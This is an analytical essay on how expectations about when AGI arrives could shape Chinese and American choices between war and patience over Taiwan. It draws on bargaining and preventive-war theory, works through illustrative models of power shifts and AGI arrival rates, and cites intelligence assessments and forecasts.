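# AGI timelines and the choice between fighting now and competing later

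## The decision and the terms needed to discuss it

A state in a serious dispute with a rival can fight while its position is good, or leave the dispute open and compete over the following years. The prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans, complicates this choice because some officials and researchers expect AGI to shift power between states quickly and perhaps permanently. The clearest present case is Taiwan, a self-governing democracy that the People's Republic of China claims as its territory and the United States supplies with weapons.

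Beijing has to decide whether to use force over Taiwan this decade or keep up its pressure on the island and wait. Washington has to decide how much risk of war it will accept to stop an attack. This involves separate decisions about what weapons to sell to Taipei, how many forces to keep within range of Chinese missiles, and whether to say in advance that the United States would fight.

A belief that AGI will arrive within 10 to 15 years, so by about 2036 to 2041, could affect both decisions. Stares and Sacks recount in *The Next Taiwan Crisis Won't Be Like the Last* that President Xi Jinping has called unification with Taiwan a prerequisite for the "great rejuvenation" of the Chinese nation, which he wants to complete by 2049. A Chinese leader who gives no thought to AGI therefore has more than two decades to achieve unification. One who expects AGI by 2040 must consider whether the balance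 of power will shift, for or against China, well before 2049. The same belief makes Taiwan's chip factories more valuable, and it makes any war that would set back a country's own AI programme more damaging to that country. Some of these effects can favour war and others discourage it, so people who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about whether to fight.

### Terms

AGI has no settled definition. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, let each contributor choose one. Most defined AGI as a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or beyond human level, with some autonomy. "Nearly all intellectual work" is a stricter test, and a forecaster who uses a looser one will tend to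 name an earlier year. *Short timelines* means the expectation, which forecasters dispute, that AGI will arrive within about 10 to 15 years.

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field that matters strategically. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the essay series Situational Awareness (2024) that the step from roughly human-level systems to much stronger ones could take only months. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much as the American coalition's technological lead over Iraq did in the Gulf War. He also describes a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. In his account, better sensors would find the quietest submarines, and swarms of tiny drones would sabotage missiles before launch. The political scientist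 James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, denies that AGI would make such a disarming strike reliable. Arguments that AGI would let one state dominate the rest usually depend on AGI first leading to superintelligence.

*Compute* is the processing power, mostly advanced chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI.

*Accepting delay* means leaving a dispute unsettled, and accepting the disadvantages, instead of forcing an outcome now. A government that accepts delay can still arm, spy, restrict exports and send patrol ships. *Acting early* means using force or high-risk coercion now to gain or keep a position before AGI arrives. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan for that purpose would count, even if China never landed troops.

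A state starts a *preventive war* because it expects to be weaker later, and a *preemptive war* because it thinks an attack on it is imminent. If Beijing attacked Taiwan because it expected American AI to leave China permanently behind, the war would be preventive, since the United States would not be about to attack. Stares and Sacks describe a preemptive case. At the first signs of a crisis, American commanders would have good reason to protect their forces in the region, before Washington had decided to intervene. Chinese planners would almost surely see those precautions as preparation for intervention, and might strike American bases first.

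Expectations about AGI bear mainly on preventive war, where the attacker looks years ahead. The gap between preventive and preemptive war could narrow, though. Miles Brundage, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state that thinks its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first".

### A political dispute and a source of chips

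The dispute over Taiwan is older than the field of AI. It dates from the end of the Chinese civil war in 1949, when the defeated Nationalist government withdrew to the island. In June 1950, days after the Korean War broke out, President Truman sent the US Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait to keep the Communists from invading and the Nationalists from trying to retake the mainland. Under his successor, Eisenhower, the United States drew up plans for nuclear strikes on China in a conflict over the island.

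China's government regards Taiwan's status as a matter of sovereignty. Asked about American intelligence on China's plans, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said the question is "entirely a matter for the Chinese people themselves" (Yang 2026, *The US is re-evaluating the threat of Chinese military action in Taiwan*, CNN). The Communist Party has never governed Taiwan, and Taipei says only the island's people can decide its future. Support there for unification has fallen, partly because Beijing's crackdown in Hong Kong convinced many Taiwanese not to trust its guarantees. The United States has no formal diplomatic relations with Taipei and has long declined to say whether it would send forces.

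The dispute over Taiwan would exist without AI, but AI has added a second reason to care who controls the island. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most powerful AI chips, using designs from American firms such as Nvidia. Analysts used to think that TSMC's factories protected Taiwan, because a war would interrupt supplies that China needed as well. But as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) explain in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, American export controls have since cut China off from the best chips, so China now has less to lose from an interruption and the United States has more. TSMC has begun production in Arizona, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States can become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. They also insist that politics will remain the main factor in Beijing's thinking, and the long history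 of the dispute supports them.

### The military position and the 2027 goal

Discussions of a Chinese attack often focus on 2027, for two reasons. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the senior American commander in the Indo-Pacific, warned Congress that China could threaten Taiwan within six years, a period commentators came to call the Davidson window. American officials also say that Xi has told the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to be ready to take the island by force by 2027, the PLA's centenary. China has never publicly confirmed such an order, as Reuters noted in The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026).

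The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) gives the official wording of the goal. By the end of 2027, the PLA must be capable of "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan, "strategic counterbalance" against the United States, and "strategic deterrence and control" against other countries in the region. Andrew Erickson put this more plainly in War on the Rocks in January 2026, writing that China wants to be able to win a war over Taiwan with acceptable losses even if America joins in, deter or limit that intervention, partly with nuclear weapons, and keep America's allies from opening other fronts.

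An observer can infer from a readiness goal of this kind when China hopes to have the option of war, but not when, or whether, Xi will use it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026), which coordinates American intelligence, judged in March 2026 that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification, and that Chinese officials see an amphibious invasion as extremely challenging, with a high risk of failure. Similarly, General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific, said in October 2026 that his command still treats 2027 as a deadline for its own preparedness, not as a forecast of war, according to *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026).

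The Washington Times (2026) reported that some China specialists think the intelligence judgment is wrong. Brent Sadler, a retired navy captain at the Heritage Foundation, argued more narrowly in Fox News' *US intel softens on China threat, says no Taiwan invasion planned* that intentions can change from one day to the next, so analysts should watch where China puts its money and materials. He has a point, because if the PLA met its goal, Xi would have one less reason to hold back, whatever he intends today.

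By October 2026, American officials thought an invasion of Taiwan before 2028 was increasingly unlikely. They told Reuters anonymously that anti-corruption purges had delayed military readiness. Only two of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, still have active occupants, one of whom is Xi. The officials also thought that Beijing wanted to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election, and that the danger would grow if the Democratic Progressive Party, which champions a separate Taiwanese identity, won a fourth term. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that reports to Congress, gave the purges less weight. According to Gertz's summary in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*, the commission's 2026 report found steady progress towards the 2027 milestone and larger, more sophisticated operations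 around Taiwan.

American analysts also disagree about whether the United States can still deter an attack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) opens with the claim that the American arsenal is now too depleted to deter one. President Trump has held back a weapons package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion, which he calls a "negotiating chip". Taiwan's legislature has passed a six-year budget of NT$240 billion (about US$7.3 billion) for drones and other unmanned systems, according to *China & Taiwan Update, August 28, 2026* (Ha, 2026).

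The Asia Society, a New York institution with a centre for China studies, concluded in December 2026 that deterrence against a large-scale attack on Taiwan still works and that 2027 is not Beijing's deadline. World Journal's article on the report, *亞洲協會報告：2027年非北京設定武統台灣期限*, relays a list by the society's David Finkelstein of six possible reasons why China has not attacked. One is the chance of American intervention. The other five are Beijing's preference for peaceful unification, its confidence that the present pressure is working, its fear of the political consequences of defeat, its doubts about how the PLA would fight, and its belief that time is on its side. If Finkelstein is right, a depleted American arsenal weakens only the first of these restraints. The belief about time is the one that an expectation of AGI could most directly strengthen or destroy.

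### Three positions

Short timelines can be a reason for patience. An unsettled dispute burdens a government every year, but if AGI is ten years away, the government has to wait only about that long. The state that leads when AGI arrives may then be able to settle the dispute on good terms, whereas a war in the meantime would use up money, chips and engineers that it needs to lead. Some Chinese conduct fits this reasoning, although AGI need not be the motive. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence expects China's leaders to reduce tension with Washington when doing so gives them time to strengthen their position. For the United States, Aschenbrenner recommends securing the AI laboratories and preserving a healthy lead, so that developers can slow down for safety at critical moments. A war that stopped chip deliveries from Taiwan would reduce that lead. Patience appeals to a government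 that expects to be ahead when AGI arrives, but China and the United States cannot both be ahead.

A government that expects to fall behind may act early. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warn that Chinese leaders might reason this way. America's lead in AI depends on Taiwanese chips, but that dependence will shrink as TSMC expands its plants abroad, so an attack on Taiwan would slow American AI most if it came soon. If Chinese leaders thought that an American breakthrough was near and that they could not catch up, they might see war as a way to achieve unification and even the competition in AI. The argument is stronger for someone who expects AGI in four years than for someone who expects it in fifteen, because fifteen years would give the United States time to rebuild its chip supply. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observes that leaders act on what they believe about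 a rival's technology, so even a mistaken fear of an AGI-enabled first strike could lead to a preventive attack.

The remaining position is that AGI is too uncertain to include in military planning. Planners can work from shipyard delivery schedules and election dates, but there is no agreed date for AGI or agreed definition of it. Official practice comes close to this view without stating it. When American intelligence lists what Beijing will weigh before using force, it names the PLA's readiness, Taiwan's politics and the likelihood of American intervention. It doesn't name AI, though the list is open-ended and the same assessment elsewhere calls AI a defining technology of the century. Chinese leaders may think that the talk of AGI is overblown, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick allow, and the experts at the Asia Society's discussion could not agree on what winning an AI race would mean. But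 a planner who leaves AGI out is still assuming that it won't affect the balance of power. Sarah Kreps goes further, arguing that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments must guess at each other's capabilities and may guess badly. On her account, the uncertainty is itself something to plan for.

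## Why an expected loss of power can lead to war

Arguments for acting early rely on the idea that shifts in power can lead to war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that analysts since Thucydides have treated uneven growth between states as a cause of war, and they apply this idea to AGI. But war also hurts a declining state, so the state needs a reason to attack instead of making a deal while its position is still good. Political scientists have worked out fairly precisely when such a reason exists, and one can use their method to estimate how near AGI would have to be before war made sense.

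### War as a failed bargain

The standard account comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). In a simple example, two people must divide $100. If they can't agree, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each of them, an expected $50 minus the $20 cost. Both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon calls the set of such deals the *bargaining range*. It exists because a fight would waste $40, which the two can share if they settle.

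The same is true if one side is much stronger. If one person had an 80% chance of winning, fighting would be worth $60 to them and nothing to the other, so both would be better off with a split of $75 and $25. An imbalance of power changes the terms of the deal, but it doesn't explain why they would fight.

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments might fail to reach a deal. They may bluff about their strength or determination, so that one of them misjudges how much it has to concede. Or they may agree completely about who would win and what each side wants, but not trust each other to keep a deal. The argument for preventive war depends on this *commitment problem*. AGI could cause wars through misjudgement too. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI capabilities the way analysts count planes or missiles, so both sides might expect to win.

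A deal could exist even over Taiwan, though sovereignty is hard to divide. Fearon accepted that an indivisible prize could in principle cause a war, though he doubted that it often did. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that even an indivisible prize leaves room for a deal. Suppose China had an even chance of taking Taiwan by force. China and the United States would both do better to toss a coin for the island, since each would have the same odds without the deaths. No government would propose this, because the loser could refuse to accept the result. So the obstacle is again that states cannot bind themselves. The model has only two players, which leaves out the people of Taiwan. Partial arrangements, such as Taiwan's present status, are also possible in practice.

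### Promises that a stronger state would not keep

A state that expects to become stronger does not want its rival to attack in the meantime, so it can offer generous terms and promise to keep them. But once the balance of power has shifted, it can demand more, and the weaker state will have to concede. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both governments would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know that the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state dominated. The declining state can therefore count on little beyond what it receives before the shift.

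According to Fearon, a declining state may fear the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack. To reason this way, Chinese leaders would only have to believe that a United States with AGI could make Taiwan's separation permanent and that China could do nothing about it. The argument doesn't depend on misunderstanding or malice. Even a well-meaning American government would find it hard to promise restraint on behalf of its successors.

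Whether this leads to war depends on the size of the shift. Fearon gives an exact condition for a shift that comes in the next period, which can be a year. Let q₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war this year and q₂ its chance from next year on. Let k be the declining state's one-off cost of war, measured in years of the whole prize. The discount factor d is the weight a state gives to a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now. The declining state attacks if

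dq₂ − q₁ > k(1 − d)².

If d = 0.95 and the losses from a war equal four years of the prize, a rise in the rival's chance of winning from 50% to 54% is enough to lead to war.

Such a small rise is enough because Fearon lets the rising state make all the demands. Once it is stronger, it takes as much as it can without provoking a war, including everything that war would have destroyed. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers and keeps that share. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize and both states are very patient, the rival's chance of winning must then jump by more than 25 percentage points to cause a war. If war would destroy half the prize, no jump is large enough. The risk of war therefore depends heavily on whether the declining state expects a stronger rival to take everything it can.

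The speed of the shift in power also matters. Powell shows that several kinds of commitment problem share a structure in which war follows when the shift within one period is larger than the *bargaining surplus*, which is what remains of the prize after each side has received as much as it could secure by fighting. In the example where war destroys a fifth of the prize, a sudden jump of 30 points could cause a war, but a gain of 3 points a year for a decade would not, because the states could adjust their bargain each year. Rendall and colleagues think that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states to adapt, or so fast that one state gains a decisive advantage before others can respond. The theory of preventive war applies far better to the fast case.

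### How near the loss has to be

In Fearon's model, the shift in power comes in the next period, but someone with short timelines may expect AGI in 10 or 15 years, so the calculation has to include the years before then. In a simple example, a declining power and its rival dispute a prize worth 1 a year. If the declining power fought now, it would win with probability p and keep the whole prize permanently. War would reduce its payoff by c a year, whether it won or lost. If it stays at peace, it holds a share s of the prize for T years, until the rival's AGI leaves it with nothing.

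The share need not be land. Beijing gets something from the present arrangement over Taiwan, because the island has not declared formal independence.

With a discount factor d, a benefit of 1 every year for ever is worth 1 + d + d² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − d). If d = 0.95, this is 20, so the whole future is worth as much as 20 years of the prize received today. War now is worth

(p − c)/(1 − d).

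Peace lasts T years and is worth

s + sd + … + sd^(T−1) = s(1 − d^T)/(1 − d).

The denominators are the same, so war now is better than lasting peace if

p − c > s(1 − d^T).

The left side is the average yearly payoff from war, after costs. The right side is the peacetime share, reduced because it will end. If T is very large, d^T is close to zero and the reduction almost disappears, so a distant loss gives little reason to fight.

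Let p = 0.5, c = 0.2 and d = 0.95. War is then worth 0.3 of the prize a year. If the power keeps half the prize in peace, war is better when 1 − d^T is below 0.6, that is, when the loss is less than about 18 years away. Someone who expects AGI within 10 to 15 years is inside that limit. If the loss is ten years away, war is worth 6.0 years of the prize and peace is worth 4.0.

The rival can try to prevent the war by conceding more in the meantime. The table shows how the limit changes with the peacetime share and the cost of war.

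| Share held in peace (s) | Yearly cost of war (c) | War now beats lasting peace if the loss is nearer than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | about 18 years |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | about 10 years |
| 1 | 0.2 | about 7 years |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | about 2 years |
| 0.5 or more | 0.5 or more | never |

If the shift in power is ten years away, the rival would have to let the declining power hold three-quarters of the prize to avoid war. With less than about seven years left, even the whole prize would not be enough, because the declining power would hold it too briefly. A modest permanent share would be worth more, but the rival cannot credibly promise it.

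The cost of war changes the limit most. When c rises from 0.2 to 0.45, the limit falls from about 18 years to about two, and when c is as high as p, war is never worthwhile. A war between nuclear powers could easily cost more than Taiwan is worth to either of them, and then the date of AGI would make no difference. However, Fearon measures cost relative to the stakes, so the same destruction should count as a much lower c for a government that thinks it is about to lose its independence than for one that thinks it is about to lose only its claim to an island. By raising the stakes, belief in AGI can make war more attractive even if it doesn't change the expected number of deaths.

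The assumption that the power ends up with nothing is also extreme. If it would keep a share r after the shift, war now is better than lasting peace only if

p − c > s(1 − d^T) + rd^T.

With s = 0.5, c = 0.2 and r = 0.2, the limit falls from about 18 years to about 8. If r is 0.3 or more, fighting now is never the better choice. In this model, a state that trusts its nuclear weapons to protect that much of what it values has no reason to fight a preventive war, however soon it expects AGI.

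Powell describes another motive for war, the expense of deterring an enemy indefinitely. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. He wondered whether duty to future generations might then require starting a war at "the most propitious moment". Spending on deterrence reduces what a state gets from peace. If the declining power in the example spent 0.1 a year on deterrence that a war would make unnecessary, its share would be worth only 0.4, and the limit would rise from about 18 years to about 27. But if both sides expected AGI to settle the contest soon, neither would expect to pay for deterrence indefinitely, and this motive would weaken.

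All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows p or c for a war over Taiwan, and a government that wanted a war could choose values to justify one. It is also unclear which state is declining. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, use the same theory with the United States as the declining state and interpret its 2018 tariffs as a preventive trade war against a rising China. In AI, China may be the state that fears being left behind.

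The theory also treats each state as a single decision-maker, but Powell shows that a ruling faction may choose war even when a deal would leave the country better off, if fighting makes the faction more likely to stay in power. The desire to stay in power could discourage Xi from war as easily as encourage him, since a failed invasion might end his rule. *War Is in the Error Term* argues more broadly that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines whether a particular crisis ends in war. The limits in the table therefore mark where a motive for war appears and are not a forecast of war.

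### Fighting now or just before the shift

The comparison so far has been between war now and no war at all. A government can also wait and fight later. If it waits k years, with k less than T, and then fights with the same odds and costs, each year of waiting brings s instead of p − c. On the same yearly scale, this plan is worth

s(1 − d^k) + d^k(p − c),

which is more than fighting now by

(1 − d^k)(s − (p − c)).

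While s exceeds p − c, the difference is positive and grows with every year of waiting, so the best time to fight is the last moment before the shift. With s = 0.5, c = 0.2 and ten years to go, fighting now is worth 6.0 years of the prize and never fighting is worth 4.0. Nine years of peace followed by war in the tenth is worth about 7.5.

This greatly weakens the argument for acting early. The 18-year limit implies that war now is better for a government than never fighting, but not that the government should attack now. If s were below p − c, the government should attack at once, even if AGI never came. China has not attacked Taiwan, which suggests that its leaders have reason to wait, because they either prefer the present arrangement to what they expect from a war or expect better odds later.

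Waiting does not make the eventual war less likely, though. In the tenth year, war is still worth 6.0 to the declining power, while the rival can hand over at most one year of the whole prize before the shift, worth 1. If both sides knew the date, the declining power would attack just before the shift, and the rival would see the attack coming. The rival would have good reason to conceal the date or to give away part of the source of its new strength. Fearon thinks a rising state can benefit from giving this up, because doing so may prevent an attack.

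The power may be unable to tell when its last chance to fight before AGI arrives will be. Suppose it plans to fight in the tenth year but might discover too late that AGI has already arrived. In that case, it keeps its share until the end of that year and has nothing afterwards. Waiting is still better than fighting now unless the chance of being too late is above about 43%. A planner who expects AGI in a known year and can watch it approach should therefore wait, but one who thinks AGI has some chance of arriving in any year has to consider the risk of being too late from the start.

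The argument faces a more serious problem if the odds of winning a war fall before AGI arrives. In the example, a year of peace yields 0.5 and a year of war yields 0.3, so a year's delay gains 0.2. Each percentage point off the chance of winning lowers the payoff from war by 0.01 a year forever, a loss with a present value of 0.19 if it begins next year. Fighting now is therefore better than fighting next year if the odds fall by slightly more than one point a year. Even if the rival concedes the whole prize in the meantime, a fall of about four points a year is enough to make fighting now better. This reasoning matters only to a power that already prefers war to its eventual fate, but for such a power, a slow military decline could be a stronger reason to attack than AGI itself.

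China's odds of winning a war could also rise over time. A Chinese planner who expects the PLA to recover from the purges has another reason to wait. But the expansion of TSMC's production abroad is a reason to fight sooner, since a war over Taiwan will do less damage to American AI in later years. A Chinese government thinking about AGI would have to weigh these two trends, neither of which depends on the exact date of AGI.

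### When the shift is uncertain or hidden

So far, this section has treated the shift in power as something that happens to the two states. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a government can choose not to make. In their model, peace prevails if the rival can see the investment perfectly, because the threat of preventive war deters the state from making an investment that would shift the balance. If the rival may not detect it, the state is tempted to build in secret and reveal the result once it is too late for the rival to prevent it. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

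Their model also includes a delay between investing and becoming stronger. In a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist David Lake describes this delay as a window in which the other side can attack. The main factors he mentions are the cost and effectiveness of war and the attacker's uncertainty about the programme. AGI might create such a window after a laboratory trains the system and before the armed forces can use it. The window could be long if the armed forces needed years to buy and integrate new weapons, but a rival might not know when it had opened.

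AGI differs from the weapons programmes in this theory in two ways. Large data centres are hard to hide, but satellite images of them do not show what the models inside can do. Companies also have commercial reasons to develop AGI, so a Chinese threat of war might not persuade the United States to give up the investment, even if China could see all of it. The theory's peaceful outcome requires a threat that stops the programme. For both reasons, AGI seems closer to the dangerous case, though this is a judgement about how the model applies, and Debs and Monteiro do not draw this conclusion themselves.

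Uncertainty about future power can also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that have to use past and present capabilities to estimate how power will shift. War still occurs for the usual reason, but less often than in models where everyone can foresee the shift, and the paper reports support for this in data on power shifts and interstate wars. The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of uncertainty. A government that is unsure how much a visible trend will matter can keep watching and revise its estimate, but one that suspects a secret programme may learn the truth only when it is too late.

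It is hard to say which kind of ignorance AGI would produce. A state that estimates future power from past power may underestimate AGI, because past armies and economies offer little evidence of its effects. This would favour peace for a time, since the state would not expect a large loss of power, but it could also lead the state to change its mind abruptly after a striking demonstration.

Rising states can try to calm such fears. Philipp Fuerst argues in a dissertation that power shifts are generally less dangerous than theorists think, because rising states have strong incentives to persuade declining ones that no great shift is coming. *Hedging for Better Bets* adds that when states are unsure whether their interests conflict, limited containment can make a rising state's cooperative behaviour more believable. In that model, preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows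 that the rising state's goals are incompatible with its own. The model offers little reassurance about Taiwan, where Beijing and Taipei have stated incompatible positions for decades.

American leaders have also done little to calm Chinese fears about AI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese official who believed him would have to assume that China would lose much more than the race if it came second. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so its leaders may not believe him.

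## The musical-chairs model

A government that knew when AGI would arrive could wait until just before that date to decide whether to fight. Nobody knows the date, so a common argument is that states should improve their position now. The argument resembles musical chairs, in which players circle a row of chairs that has too few seats for everyone. The music stops without warning, and a player who is too far from a free chair is out. On this view, states compete for position until AGI arrives, and a state that is badly placed at that moment stays badly placed.

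The more familiar image is a race, which leads to different advice. A runner can bring the end of a race closer by speeding up, but in musical chairs someone outside the game controls the music, so players can only choose where to stand. A column for the Lowy Institute criticizes the word "race" for suggesting a finish line, a winner and a loser. Musical chairs also has a winner and a loser, but it ends at a random moment instead of at a finish line.

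### Five premises

The usual case for beating China to AGI looks straightforward but conceals several premises, as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out. The same is true of the musical-chairs model, which needs five:

1. AGI will arrive soon, at a moment nobody can predict.
2. Its arrival will fix the ranking of states.
3. A state's position just before AGI arrives will decide its place in that ranking.
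4. One side's gain is the other side's loss.
5. The players cannot change the moment of arrival.

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts who see AI speeding up research think superintelligent AI may arrive as early as 2027. *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives superintelligence about a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2031.

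The same essay explains why the ranking might become permanent. It argues that technology cannot rapidly change the balance of power for long, because a state that gained a decisive strategic advantage would use it to secure its position before another state could gain one. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* considers an economic version, in which countries without their own advanced AI permanently lose the ability to compete, but adds that the real world may be more complicated.

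A state's position just before AGI arrives matters most if small leads grow. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that they would, because once AI does most AI research, the state with the best AI also improves its AI fastest. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* accepts that a lead of a few months could matter in such a feedback loop, but doubts that the loop will occur while compute is often the limiting resource.

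If states care only about rank, one state's gain is by definition another's loss. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will guard their relative power because no higher authority can guarantee their safety. Politicians and executives often go further and describe a contest with a single prize. When a reporter asked President Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he answered with his line about winning AI, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives promoted this view. One of them was Wang, who told the new president that America must win the "AI War".

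The musical-chairs model's least realistic premise is that nobody can change when AGI arrives. Private companies do most of the work on AGI, so no government can choose the date, but governments can speed the companies up or slow them down. In a formal model by RAND, states keep having reasons to accelerate until they find ways to coordinate. Still, the premise makes the musical-chairs model simple enough to calculate with.

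### Two formulas

Let h be the *arrival rate*, the assumed chance per year that AGI arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. If h is constant, the average wait is 1/h years. An average wait of 12 years means that h is 1/12, or about 8% a year, and that AGI has an even chance of arriving within about 8 years. A constant rate also means that a player learns nothing about the remaining wait from the time already passed. After five years without AGI, the expected remaining wait is still 12 years.

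Now suppose that a state gains something by acting early, such as a stock of advanced chips or a piece of territory. Rivals respond and technology changes, so the gain may disappear. Let k be the chance per year that it does. The gain then survives for t years with probability e^(−kt), while the probability density of AGI arriving at time t is he^(−ht). Multiplying these and adding up over every possible t gives the chance that the gain still holds when AGI arrives:

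h/(h + k).

The chance that AGI arrives before the gain disappears is AGI's arrival rate divided by the sum of that rate and the rate at which the gain disappears.

Waiting is also dangerous, because a war may break out for some other reason before AGI arrives. If the chance of this is w per year, the same reasoning gives the chance of war before arrival:

w/(w + h).

The table applies both formulas to three average waits. The middle one corresponds to short timelines of 10 to 15 years.

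| Average wait for AGI | Chance that a gain still counts if it lasts 6 months on average | If it lasts 5 years | If it lasts 50 years | Chance of war before AGI, at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 14% | 63% | 94% | 6% |
| 12 years | 4% | 29% | 81% | 19% |
| 30 years | 2% | 14% | 63% | 38% |

Shorter timelines strengthen both the case for acting early and the case for waiting. If a gain lasts five years on average (k = 1/5), cutting the average wait from 30 years to 3 raises the chance that the gain still counts from 14% to 63%, which favours acting early. But it also lowers the chance of war while waiting from 38% to 6%, which favours patience.

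Acting early can also cause a war immediately, and a shorter wait for AGI does not reduce that risk. Suppose an action carried a 20% risk of immediate war but removed all later risk. Acting would be about as dangerous as waiting if AGI were 12 years away on average, and more than three times as dangerous as waiting if AGI were 3 years away.

The kind of gain matters as much as the date. A state that wants territory would make much the same choice whether AGI was 3 years away or 12, because territory usually lasts. *The great AI game*, from oiip, an Austrian institute of international affairs, describes a consistent pattern in which open-source models close the gap to the best models within months. A state that wants a lead in AI models therefore has to keep renewing it until AGI arrives. The expected date of AGI makes the most difference for gains that last a few years, such as a rival's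 temporary loss of chip supplies.

The war risk of 2% a year is only an illustration, and some forecasts have been much higher. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes odds from the prediction site Manifold of about 22% for an invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, which imply a risk of roughly 11% a year. At that rate, the chance of war before AGI would be 25% if the average wait for AGI were 3 years, 57% if it were 12 and 77% if it were 30. In October 2026, after these odds were given, American officials judged an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, so the odds are probably too high now. But they apparently leave out blockades. The essay's main point is that a war could begin for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* suggests that a long American war over Iran could give Beijing an opportunity.

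Uncertainty about the arrival rate itself also affects the results. Suppose a planner gives equal weight to an average wait of 3 years and one of 30. The planner should work out the chance that a five-year gain still counts under each forecast and then average the two, which gives 38%. Using the midpoint of the two waits, 16.5 years, gives only 23%. The midpoint understates the value of an early gain because the gain would be much more likely to count if the shorter forecast were right.

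The advice changes again if states get some warning. If a state were sure of one year's notice and acted only then, a five-year gain would have an 82% chance of lasting until AGI arrives. With an average wait of 12 years and no notice, the chance is only 29%. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that states will struggle to detect the tipping point and so have reason to act pre-emptively. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* places the danger in the opposite case, where progress is predictable or visible and a state that is behind can see that waiting will weaken its position. Both could be right, since the pressure to attack would be concentrated in the last months if progress were visible and spread over the whole wait if it were hidden.

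### Who should wait

In the model, as in the arguments over Taiwan, a state should wait if it expects to lead in AI but has reason to disrupt if it expects to trail.

A simple example shows how strong these motives are. Suppose that first place is worth 1 to whichever state holds it when AGI arrives. The leader has an 80% chance of first place and the laggard has 20%. The laggard can make the contest even for about five years, for example by cutting off the leader's chips. This would raise its chance by 30 percentage points, but only if the effect lasted until AGI arrived. Multiplying 0.3 by the chances in the table gives the value of the disruption to the laggard, which is 0.19 if the average wait is 3 years, 0.09 if it is 12 and 0.04 if it is 30. The laggard should disrupt if it expects to lose less than this by doing so.

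The leader would lose exactly as much from disruption as the laggard would gain, so it should be willing to offer up to that amount to prevent it. Because disruption also does damage of its own, both sides could in principle gain from a deal. In practice, the leader might have to hand over chips, which would help the laggard catch up. It could instead promise fair treatment after AGI arrives, but that promise would run into the commitment problem.

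*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* similarly predicts that laggards are likely to attack the leader's AI programme once they realise that they will eventually lose everything, even if this leads to a highly destructive war. The prediction depends on laggards expecting a total loss. In the example above, the laggard still has one chance in five if it does nothing, so it has something to lose by attacking.

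### China and the United States

China is well behind the United States in compute. Zee News' *AI की अगली महाशक्ति कौन?* reported an estimate that the largest Chinese internet companies would spend only 15 to 20% as much on AI infrastructure in 2026 as the big American cloud companies. If compute decides the ranking, China is the laggard and, under the model, has a reason to disrupt the supply of chips from Taiwan.

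The quality of AI models supports the same conclusion, but much more weakly. Zee News also cited Stanford's AI Index, which found that the gap in measured performance between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7% by March 2026. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, says the American lead has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months. A Chinese leader who thought that models decided the ranking might reasonably expect to catch up without a war.

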